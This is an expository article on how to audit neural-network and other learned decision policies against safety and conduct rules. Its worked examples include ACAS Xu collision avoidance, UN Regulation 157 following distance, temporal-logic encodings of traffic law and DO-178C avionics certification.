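# Auditing learned policies against rules written for explicit decision logic

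## What the rules ask for and what a learned policy is

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to decisions that a computer fitted to data or to a numerical reward, rather than one that a person wrote out. Auditing it means checking whether it obeys the rules that apply to it. Such policies advise doctors, steer cars, score credit applicants and drive language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using a text-generating model. Many safety and conduct rules were developed around explicit decision logic, meaning conditions, tables or code that a person can read and whose parts each trace back to a requirement. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, observes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of a design. That assumption does not carry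 over readily to a system that learned its task.

### A hand-written rule

Suppose an aircraft's computer must tell the pilot what to do about another aircraft nearby. It receives two numbers: t, the seconds until the two aircraft are closest, and h, how many feet its own aircraft will be above the other at that moment (negative if below). A person might write the following rule, with thresholds invented for the example.

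```
1   read t and h
2   if t > 25:
3       answer "clear"
4   else if h > 400 or h < -400:
5       answer "clear"
6   else if h >= 0:
7       answer "climb"
8   else:
9       answer "descend"
10  repeat after one second
```

An inspector can read this code and match its lines to requirements. Lines 4 and 5, for example, would implement a requirement that forbids alerts when the aircraft will pass more than 400 feet apart vertically, and changing the limit to 500 feet would mean editing line 4. Five inputs exercise every branch, including both halves of line 4: t = 30 with h = 0, then t = 20 with h at 600, −600, 100 and −100. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for evidence of this kind. The inspector can also find omissions by reading the code. Line 9 issues advice to descend even at 300 feet above the ground, but real systems suppress that advice at low altitude.

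Hand-written logic on real aircraft is much harder to inspect. Regulators require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide, and its core resembles the ten lines above. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the steps in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and alerts if the time to closest approach and the miss distance are both small. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Finally, it picks the mildest vertical rate that gives enough separation. Engineers added many rules around this core to handle sensor noise, slow pilots, reversals and encounters with several aircraft at once. A project report for the FAA,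 *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), says that the logic contains heuristic rules whose justification has been lost. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, quotes Michael Castle, an engineer under contract to the FAA, as saying that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode".

Legibility comes in degrees, and a legible rule can still be wrong. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One pilot had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, against the system's advice to climb, and the logic did not allow the other aircraft's advisory to reverse. But the conditions for a reversal were written down, and engineers later wrote a modification for that situation.

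### The same decision as a network

A neural network computes its answer in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The networks in this literature mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives a score for each possible decision, and the best score wins. For whole seconds and feet, a network with five nodes in its middle, or "hidden", layer can reproduce the ten-line rule exactly:

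```
A = max(0, t - 25)
B = max(0, h - 400)
C = max(0, -h - 400)
D = max(0, h)
E = max(0, -h)

clear   = A + B + C
climb   = 0.6 - E
descend = 0.5 - D
```

With t = 20 and h = 100, "clear" scores 0, "climb" 0.6 and "descend" −99.5, so the answer is "climb". A patient reader can still follow this network, because a person chose its numbers and the thresholds 25 and 400 are visible among them. Training almost never produces numbers like these. It typically spreads the two thresholds across most of the 33 weights and biases in a network of this shape. There is also no single correct setting to look for, because doubling every number that feeds node A and halving every weight that leads out of it leaves every decision unchanged.

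*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives an even smaller example, a network with one input, two hidden nodes and one output. The network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The instruction "copy the input" isn't written anywhere in its weights, so someone has to derive it, which is possible with four weights but not with several hundred thousand.

Branch testing also reveals almost nothing about a network's decisions. The program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of tests can execute all of its code. The FAA roadmap describes the steps that lead from a high-level requirement to the finished design and concludes that with learned systems "those links are broken", since nobody can trace thousands of weights to the requirements.

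### Training, freezing and conditions of use

Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples with the right answers attached. The weights start out random, a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of right answers. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for what follows, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. An auditor can often check a supervised policy against its examples. With a policy trained on reward, the auditor may have nothing to check against except the reward, which is only someone's attempt to express the rule in numbers.

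A developer can freeze a policy's weights before release or let them keep changing in service. The FAA calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". Learned policies fit the existing system fairly well because an applicant assures one version, then repeats the process for each retrained version. Nobody can qualify every version of a policy that keeps learning, and the FAA treats such systems as a research topic.

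Evidence about either kind holds only within an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is approved to work. For a network, this may be little more than a list of input ranges. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain this way for collision avoidance and notes that other researchers have added weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A network also returns scores for inputs far outside its domain, and the scores do not indicate that those inputs are outside it.

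### The running example: ACAS Xu

By the 2000s TCAS had become hard to change, because small edits shifted the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that engineers could not easily predict (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of an encounter, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the penalty for each outcome. Near mid-air collisions carry a large penalty, while alerts and reversals carry small ones. An algorithm called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision to find the expected penalty of every advisory in every state. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and issues the advisory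 with the lowest expected penalty.

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. Seven inputs describe the encounter between the controlled aircraft and the other aircraft, called the intruder. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the input ranges below for the published networks.

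| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | full circle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | full circle |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until vertical separation is lost | nine values, 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | the five advisories |

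Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the horizontal logic, which has seven inputs. Engineers reduced the table by a factor of 180 by dropping states where neighbouring scores hardly differ, but it still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives a practical target of less than 120 megabytes for older certified avionics. Even a current flight management computer cited by Christensen and colleagues has only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for the reduced table.

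Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen proposed using supervised learning to train a network on the table's answers, then carrying the network instead of the table. In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error in a score can change the advice. With an ordinary loss function, the network kept the table's turning advisories in only 72–74% of states. A loss that penalised such changes more heavily raised this to 90–94%. The single large network also took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the nine time values and the five previous advisories. In the set that researchers usually analyse, each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and about 13,300 weights and biases. The full set has about 600,000, which fit into less than 3 megabytes.

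These networks are research prototypes that compress an early prototype of the table. The standard for the system is *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), published by RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards. It runs to 1,935 pages and includes a volume on the design of the algorithm. The decision logic used in operation still consists of certified look-up tables (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). Researchers who find a proof or a collision in the 45 networks therefore learn about a method of auditing, but little about any aircraft in service.

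The table is an unusual case of explicit logic because nobody wrote its entries, and the FAA roadmap even describes ACAS X as a product of machine learning. But the table is a finite list, and an inspector can look up any entry. It also gives the networks a reference logic, because it defines the correct decision in every listed state. Most learned policies have no such reference, which makes ACAS Xu a favourable case for an auditor.

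### What an audit may ask

An auditor may want to know whether the rule is stated correctly, whether the policy obeys it, or whether the policy will still obey it after the model or conditions change. People confuse these questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for answering another.

An audit that checks only whether a network agrees with its reference table can miss faults in the table itself. Julian and colleagues found that their reference table often split an alert in two, announcing "clear of conflict" while the threat was still there and then alerting again. They had its values corrected. A network that agreed perfectly with the earlier table would have reproduced the fault and passed such an audit.

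Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with look-up tables of nearly 90 million states each. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it gave a turn. An average over all states would hide this gap, because "clear" covers so much of the table. Compression may not explain the whole gap. The five tables together hold several times as many states as the table Julian and colleagues compressed, so the comparison probably mixes errors in the networks with revisions to the table. Other researchers have proved that particular networks satisfy particular rules, and have found inputs for which networks break other rules.

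A network is awkward to change because it has no separate lines of logic to edit. When Julian and colleagues deleted the least important connections from their large network, the resulting changes in its advice were "sporadic and global", since a weight in an early layer can affect every score. Evidence about one version therefore does not automatically apply to the next, even after a small adjustment. The environment can also change. TCAS rests on assumptions about traffic density that suited the 1990s, and it issued more and more needless alerts as traffic increased, though its code had not changed.

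According to a literature review cited by Christensen and colleagues, no single method of certification is enough at every level of risk. An audit therefore has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Development records document how a manufacturer chose the data, trained the model and checked each stage. Clinical performance studies measure how often a medical device gives the right output for real patients. Tests run the policy on selected situations and compare its decisions with the rule. Proofs establish by computation that no input in a stated range breaks a precisely worded version of the rule. Explanations describe in readable form why the policy decides as it does, sometimes using a simpler model that imitates it. Run-time checks use separate, conventional software to compare each decision with the rule while the system runs. Records from use document what the system did after release,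 in conditions its developers may not have foreseen.

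## Turning written rules into properties that can be checked

Before an auditor can test a policy against a sentence of law, someone must restate the sentence as a formal property, precise enough for a computer to decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. How much of the rule this restatement preserves depends largely on what the rule constrains, so the table below sorts rules on that basis. Its driving examples come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorway-type roads. The lending examples are simplified versions of common rules.

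| What the rule constrains | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | The system may not operate above 130 km/h | One situation and the system's response |
| A sequence of events | In a lane change, the indicator comes on before the car moves towards the lane marking and goes off after lane keeping resumes | A record of situations and responses over time |
| A rate, or a comparison between groups | A lender must approve equally qualified men and women at similar rates | Many decisions on a representative sample, with each applicant's sex |
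| The reasons for a decision | A lender may not refuse credit because of an applicant's race | Evidence of what led to the decision |
| The way the system was developed | The manufacturer must run a process to manage compliance over the system's lifetime | Documents and inspections of the company |

An auditor can state rules about single decisions and sequences entirely in terms of inputs and outputs. Rules about rates also concern inputs and outputs, but across a whole population, and checking them requires a group label that the lender's model may never receive.

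Rules about reasons only partly fit this form. An auditor can change the race on an application, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. But this test won't detect a problem if the model never receives race and relies on postcode instead. Regulation 157 also requires a reason for an ordinary lane change, such as a slower vehicle ahead. A checker can confirm that there was a slower vehicle, but not that the system changed lanes because of it. Confirming that a reason existed is probably enough for road safety, but it is not enough for discrimination law, because a lender can nearly always point to some lawful ground for a refusal.

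Rules about how a network is developed, such as record-keeping requirements, cannot be written as properties of its outputs, because two networks with identical weights give the same outputs for the same inputs even if only one developer kept records.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A property of a single decision usually has two parts. The precondition describes the situations in which the rule applies, and the postcondition describes what the output must be in those situations. For the ten-line collision-avoidance rule in the previous section, one property is "if t > 25, the answer is 'clear'".

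The five-node network given there reproduces the ten-line rule for whole seconds. But with t = 25.5 and h = 100, it scores "clear" at 0.5 and "climb" at 0.6, so it outputs "climb" and breaks the property. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the aircraft's computer ever supplies fractions of a second. The English version of the rule leaves this open, so the precondition has to specify whether t can be fractional.

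Traffic rules have the same form. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides each rule into a premise about the current situation, which includes any exceptions, and a conclusion about what the car must do. It also separates codification from concretisation. Codification gives the rule a logical structure, such as "if overtaking, keep a safe distance". Concretisation, which requires most of the legal judgement, then defines "overtaking" and "safe distance" in measurable terms.

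### Rules about time

Temporal logic extends this form to sequences. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". It can express "if the light is red, the car eventually stops", but it has no way to express a duration. *TR2MTL* by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), an early attempt to have a language model translate traffic rules, uses metric temporal logic for that reason. This logic attaches a time interval to each operator, as in "eventually, within 3 seconds". Some versions also have operators that look backwards. A rule for stop signs might then read:

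```
always (  the car passes the stop line at a stop sign,
          and no traffic light is working
          implies
          at some earlier time, for 3 seconds,
          the line was just ahead and the car stood still  )
```

Metric temporal logic gives a verdict of true or false. Signal temporal logic works on measured quantities and can also give a robustness score, a number that indicates how comfortably a behaviour satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it. The score follows from a few definitions:

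- A comparison such as d ≥ 20 scores d − 20.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Not A" reverses the sign. "A implies B" means "not A, or B".
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the interval, and "eventually" the highest.

A positive score means the behaviour satisfies the rule, and a negative score means it breaks the rule. The definitions do not determine whether a score of exactly zero satisfies the rule. *μDrive* (2024), which applies the score to traffic laws, counts zero as a violation and treats a low positive score as a warning that a violation is near.

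### The following distance in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 states one of its rules almost as a formula already. While the car is moving at up to 60 km/h, its distance from the vehicle in front must be at least its speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. The text in force since January 2023 gives these values for passenger cars and light vans:

| Speed (km/h) | 7.2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
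|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time gap (s) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 20.8 | 26.7 |

The following distance may never be less than 2 metres, and heavier vehicles need longer gaps. Above 60 km/h, the car must keep whatever minimum the country of operation sets. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* page lists four later supplements, the last from June 2025, and its summaries of them include no change to this rule. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

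Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, d the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, and gap(v) the time gap from the table. The rule becomes:

```
always (  0 < v ≤ 16.67 and a vehicle is ahead in the lane
          implies  d ≥ max(2, v × gap(v))  )
```

The regulation still leaves a small choice, because it calls for linear interpolation between the listed speeds without specifying whether to interpolate the time gap or the distance. At 45 km/h, the required distance is 18.1 metres by one method and 18.2 metres by the other.

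In an invented trace, the automated car follows another at 50 km/h. At second 2 a third car, also doing 50 km/h, cuts in 12 metres ahead, and the automated car slows gently to 40 km/h. The score in the last column is the actual gap minus the required one.

| Second | Speed (km/h) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 26.0 | 20.8 | +5.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 26.0 | 20.8 | +5.2 |
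| 2 | 50 | 12.0 | 20.8 | −8.8 |
| 3 | 45 | 12.7 | 18.1 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 40 | 14.8 | 15.6 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 17.6 | 15.6 | +2.0 |

"Always" takes the lowest value, so the score for the trace is −8.8 and the car has broken the rule. Applying the definitions strictly to the whole formula, including the precondition, gives −4.2 instead, because a car can also satisfy the formula by reaching 60 km/h, where the rule stops applying. At second 3, this car was 4.2 metres per second short of that speed. This calculation compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. The verdict is the same either way, but an auditor should be wary of ranking systems by such scores.

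The verdict itself is unfair to the car, which did nothing wrong. The regulation allows for this. If another vehicle temporarily disrupts the distance, for instance by cutting in, the car must restore it "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking", unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. One way to encode this is to require that, at every moment, the gap is adequate now or becomes so within T seconds:

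```
always ( eventually, within T seconds:  d ≥ max(2, v × gap(v)) )
```

The trace passes with a score of +2.0 when T = 3 but fails with a score of −0.8 when T = 2, and the regulation doesn't specify T. The formula is also too permissive, because it would pass a car that tailgated by choice and dropped back for a moment every three seconds.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, handles the same problem in German law by adding the cut-in to the precondition, so that the distance rule doesn't apply for three seconds after a cut-in begins. The invented trace passes this version too, but so would a car that sped up towards the one cutting in during those three seconds.

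No choice of T fully captures "next available opportunity", because the phrase depends on what the car could have done. If a lorry was close behind, the car may not have had an opportunity to slow at second 3. "Harsh braking" also has no numerical threshold. Regulation 157 uses a braking level of 5 m/s² to define an imminent collision risk, while Maierhofer and colleagues treat 2 m/s² as abrupt. The car in the trace brakes at 1.4 m/s² and passes under either threshold, but a car that braked at 3 m/s² would pass only under the 5 m/s² threshold. The amended text keeps both phrases from the original wording, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, and adds a duty to address "significant string instability", meaning braking that grows as it passes back from car to car.

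### What researchers have encoded

Maierhofer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, encoded nine rules for German motorways. The rules cover following distance, unnecessary braking, speed, impeding traffic, stopping, passing on the right, turning around or reversing, keeping a lane clear for emergency vehicles, and making room for merging cars. The team started from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, then restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could review it before the researchers wrote it as a formula.

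The paper defines the vague terms with numbers. "Congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h. A "slightly higher speed" than the lane to the left means a difference of less than 20 km/h. A car impedes traffic if it drives at least 54 km/h below the speed it could reasonably choose. These values are listed as "user-defined", so another auditor could pick different ones.

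The researchers then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each for several seconds. About 37% broke the distance rule, 22% broke the speed rule, and 63% broke at least one of the rules tested. The encoding of the distance rule is lenient. It requires enough room for a car to stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes fully, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s². For two cars at 50 km/h that comes to 4.6 metres, compared with 20.8 metres in Regulation 157. By this measure, the cut-in in the invented trace never broke the distance rule. People take longer than 0.3 seconds to react, so a formula fitted to human drivers would probably have led to more violations. A network trained to imitate recorded driving would therefore learn from many examples that break the rule.

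All the vehicles complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but only because none stopped or reversed and no congestion occurred. Any system satisfies a property whose precondition never arises, so an auditor needs to know how often each precondition held.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, adds five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority roads and left turns. The three seconds in the stop-sign rule, set out above, are again a chosen parameter, since the sign only requires drivers to stop and give way. About 90% of recorded vehicles complied, which is low given that most never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Those that broke it rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and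 police signals, and assume a clear view of the junction.

Real traffic also forces choices between rules. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues include informal expectations of reasonable driving among the rules of the road, and give an example ranking in which keeping clear of pedestrians outranks staying in lane, which outranks the speed limit. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses planning when a car cannot satisfy every rule. A checker for such a system must take the ranking into account, or it will report a fault whenever a car swerves out of its lane to avoid a pedestrian.

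Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that compliance with traffic rules "can be fully controlled, unless other traffic participants breach them". That is plausible once someone has encoded the rules and settled every number, but a court might not accept those numbers.

### Why rules written for explicit logic carry over badly

Legislators often leave terms open on purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the phrase "open texture" to describe how a general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe in which competent speakers disagree. His best-known example is a rule that bars vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Regulation 157 contains many such terms. It requires the system to be free of "unreasonable risks" and to respond to collisions that a "competent and careful human driver" would recognise.

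Regulators can close some of these gaps. Regulation 157 forbids a lane change that forces an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate", and it gives limits for ordinary lane changes that an auditor can check. Where no more specific traffic rule applies, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the distance between the vehicles must not fall below what the automated car travels in one second. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to judge cases on poor evidence. Automated vehicles record their surroundings, so this reason applies less to them.

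Exceptions are a second difficulty. A programmer who writes "never cross a solid line" eventually has to decide what the car does when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the answer becomes a branch that an inspector can read. With a learned policy, nobody has to make that decision, and the car's behaviour depends on the training examples or the reward. If the formal property also omits the exception, the checker will either report sensible behaviour as a violation or, if the policy is trained against the property, help to produce a car that waits behind the lorry indefinitely. Regulation 157 lists four situations in which a suitably equipped car may deliberately cross a marking, including to drive around an obstacle, but many rules have no such list.

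Rules are hardest to check when their conditions refer to things that none of the network's inputs represent. The inputs to ACAS Xu are named quantities such as distance and speed, so an auditor can write a precondition directly on them. A camera-based driving network may instead receive an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 6 million numbers. None of these numbers means "pedestrian" or "distance to the car in front", and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. The auditor can still state the rule in terms of physical objects and distances and measure those separately, for example with instruments on a test track. The motorway study did something similar by taking vehicle positions from drone recordings. But the rule is then a property of the car on the road, which a program cannot prove from the network's weights.

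### Translating policies by machine

Writing formal properties by hand is slow, and several groups now use language models to do it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic law, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules.

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, do the same for hospital policies based on European and US privacy law. Each rule has a trigger and a constraint. For example, anyone who reads a patient's record (the trigger) must be that patient's doctor (the constraint). Their program searches the hospital's logs for events that match the trigger and reports a violation if it cannot prove the constraint from the stored facts. They tested it on synthetic data and describe the method as free of false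 positives. This claim holds only relative to the encoded rule and the stored facts. Under the example rule, the program would report an emergency doctor who opened an unconscious stranger's record. It would also report a patient's own doctor if a clerk had forgotten to record the assignment.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to guarantee a translation, a system for language-model agents. A language model reads a written policy, lists its rules and writes a small program to check each one. For instance, a shop's policy might allow refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment source. The checker for this rule tests whether the payment source and the refund target are the same. It returns "true" or "false", or "unknown" if a value is missing.

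In a stricter version, the language model works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the checkers, and then a proof that each checker agrees exactly with its rule in the specification, so a person no longer has to read the checkers' code.

Bhat and colleagues tried both versions on a benchmark of 114 customer-service tasks for a telephone company, with a small model as the agent and the checkers correcting it as it worked. The agent scored 32% without checkers, 84% with the automatically translated Lean checkers and 88% with human-validated checkers in ordinary code. But the 88% depended heavily on rules that the written policy did not contain. Checkers drawn from the policy alone raised the score only to 42%. Adding rules that the researchers inferred from failed runs raised it to 71%, and adding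 checks based on each customer's request raised it to 88%. In one case the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 gigabytes of data, while the task required exactly 2, so even a perfectly faithful translation of the policy would have let the agent get the task wrong.

The Lean proof covers only the link between the specification and the checker. A person must still compare the specification with the original text, make sure that its rules don't conflict, and look for rules that the text only implies. Bhat and colleagues name these implied rules as a limit of their method. The values that reach the checker must also be correct. Errors at this stage were rare in their tests, with none in 14,600 actions by agents, but those actions were structured commands with labelled fields, which a camera image lacks. Vague policies also made the checkers cautious. Given a warning against acting "before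 obtaining the necessary information", they probably blocked some legitimate actions.

### Is vagueness a special problem for learned policies?

A sceptic might reply that none of this is new. Whoever programs a lane-keeping system by hand also has to decide what "next available opportunity" means. Writing the logic explicitly doesn't guarantee that such decisions are carefully considered, since the logic of TCAS contains rules whose justification nobody remembers.

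To test this reply on the recovery clause, suppose one manufacturer writes a controller that restores the gap within three seconds, and another trains a network on recorded driving. A regulator who chooses a value for T and a limit on braking can run both cars through the same thousand cut-ins and score them with the same formula. The sceptic is right that the learned policy gives the regulator no extra interpreting to do here.

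The difference matters when the regulator has not chosen a value or wants to change it. An inspector can find, question and correct the three-second value in the hand-written controller, but the network contains no such number. It may recover in two seconds behind a car and five behind a motorcycle because drivers in the recordings did so, and the inspector will discover this only if they think to test motorcycles. If the regulator later settles on two seconds, only the manufacturer of the hand-written controller can make the change by editing a line of code.

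Missing variables are a weaker argument against learned policies than they may seem, because part of the difficulty comes from a design choice that the manufacturer could make differently. A hand-written controller that gets its distances from a camera also depends on a network to estimate them, but it receives each estimate as a named quantity that an auditor can compare with a laser measurement. A single network that goes straight from image to steering provides no such estimate to check.

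## Avionics certification and the records of development

Regulators approve aircraft software mainly by inspecting records of how a company developed it. The standard DO-178C defines those records. RTCA published it in 2011, and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues it as ED-12C. The standard lists objectives for the developer, and an applicant must produce evidence for each one that applies.

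### How DO-178C audits a program

Developers start from what the aircraft system needs its software to do. They write high-level requirements, which define the software's behaviour, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. The table shows one requirement of the ten-line collision-avoidance rule at each of these stages.

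| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Do not distract the pilot with traffic that will pass safely above or below |
| High-level requirement | Give no alert if the aircraft will pass more than 400 feet apart vertically |
| Low-level requirement | If h > 400 or h < −400, answer "clear" |
| Source code | Lines 4 and 5 |
| Test | t = 20, h = 600; expected answer "clear" |

The developer records these links in both directions, so an inspector can check that each requirement led to code and a test, and that each line of code comes from a requirement. Line 10 of the rule, which repeats the calculation every second, does not come from any requirement in the table. DO-178C calls a requirement that designers add in this way "derived", and the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system must review it.

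Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. Some tests use ordinary inputs and others use abnormal ones, such as a missing altitude. While the tests run, a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code they exercise and which parts. If some code never runs, the testers may have missed a requirement, the requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

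The amount of evidence depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which safety engineers assign to a function according to the worst effect its failure could have.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
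| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program alerts the pilot if A and (B or C), where A means that the closest approach is at most 25 seconds away, B means that the aircraft will pass within 400 feet vertically, and C means that the intruder is changing altitude. Four tests are enough:

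| Test | A | B | C | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. With more conditions, the difference grows quickly. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations but may need only 21 tests for MC/DC.

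At DAL B, tests 1 and 2 would cover this decision sufficiently. If a programmer wrote "alert if A or (B and C)" by mistake, the code would pass both. At DAL A, the coverage tool would report that the tests had not shown B or C to matter. The testers would then have to add a test with A false and both B and C true, and the program would give an alert that the requirements do not allow. But the tool measures only the code as written. If the programmer forgot B and C and wrote "alert if A", tests 1 and 2 would satisfy even MC/DC, and only a test drawn from the requirements, such as test 3, would expose the mistake. The five inputs that exercised every branch of the ten-line rule also happen to satisfy MC/DC.

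None of this measures how often the software fails. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by running many pumps until they wear out, but software does not wear out. An error in it is present in every copy from the first flight and causes a failure when certain inputs trigger it. The usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody could test for long enough to demonstrate that. DO-178C is instead based on the assumption that more careful development leaves fewer errors. The safety record of certified avionics supports this assumption, although nobody has worked out what failure rate a given DAL corresponds to.

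### Where the links break

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering society that also writes aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning. It first looked for places where existing standards fail, and published the results as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known as the statement of concerns. The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarize the problem as three differences between conventional software and learned models. Engineers build conventional software from written knowledge, whereas a learned model comes from data. They also design conventional software so that other people can understand it, but nobody designs the inside of a network that way. Finally, a network's low-level design does not trace to functional requirements as conventional source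 code does.

When a system is learned, part of the designer's intent is in the training data instead of the requirements. An engineer who wants a network to find a runway in fog supplies labelled pictures of foggy runways, because nobody can write down how fog changes each pixel. An inspector therefore has to examine the pictures to learn what the designer intended. If the fog pictures are missing, the effect is the same as a missing requirement, but the requirements document will look complete.

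Some traceability remains. The FAA roadmap treats the learned algorithm itself as the lowest level of requirements. A developer can still trace the code on the aircraft to the file of weights and show that the program uses the right numbers, but cannot trace it back any further.

Structural coverage also loses its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test of a network can reach 100% coverage. A stricter measure that requires each node to be on (above zero) in one test and off (at zero) in another would help little, as the five-node network in the first section shows. With t = 30 and h = 600, nodes A, B and D are on and the other two are off. With t = 20 and h = −600, C and E are on and the rest are off. These two tests put every node in both states, but the output is "clear" both times, so neither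 test checks an instruction to climb or descend.

The committee's other concerns include gaps in the training data, unexpected behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to find, and the effect of statistical errors on neighbouring systems designed to receive exact values. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add that developers train networks on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert them to run on small embedded processors. The conversion can change a network's outputs slightly, so evidence about the trained model may not hold for the installed one.

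### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded by extending the idea of process evidence to training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes its early reasoning that assurance should shift to the correctness and completeness of the data and to the learning itself. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on the data it receives in operation. It calls the planned activities that provide this confidence "learning assurance".

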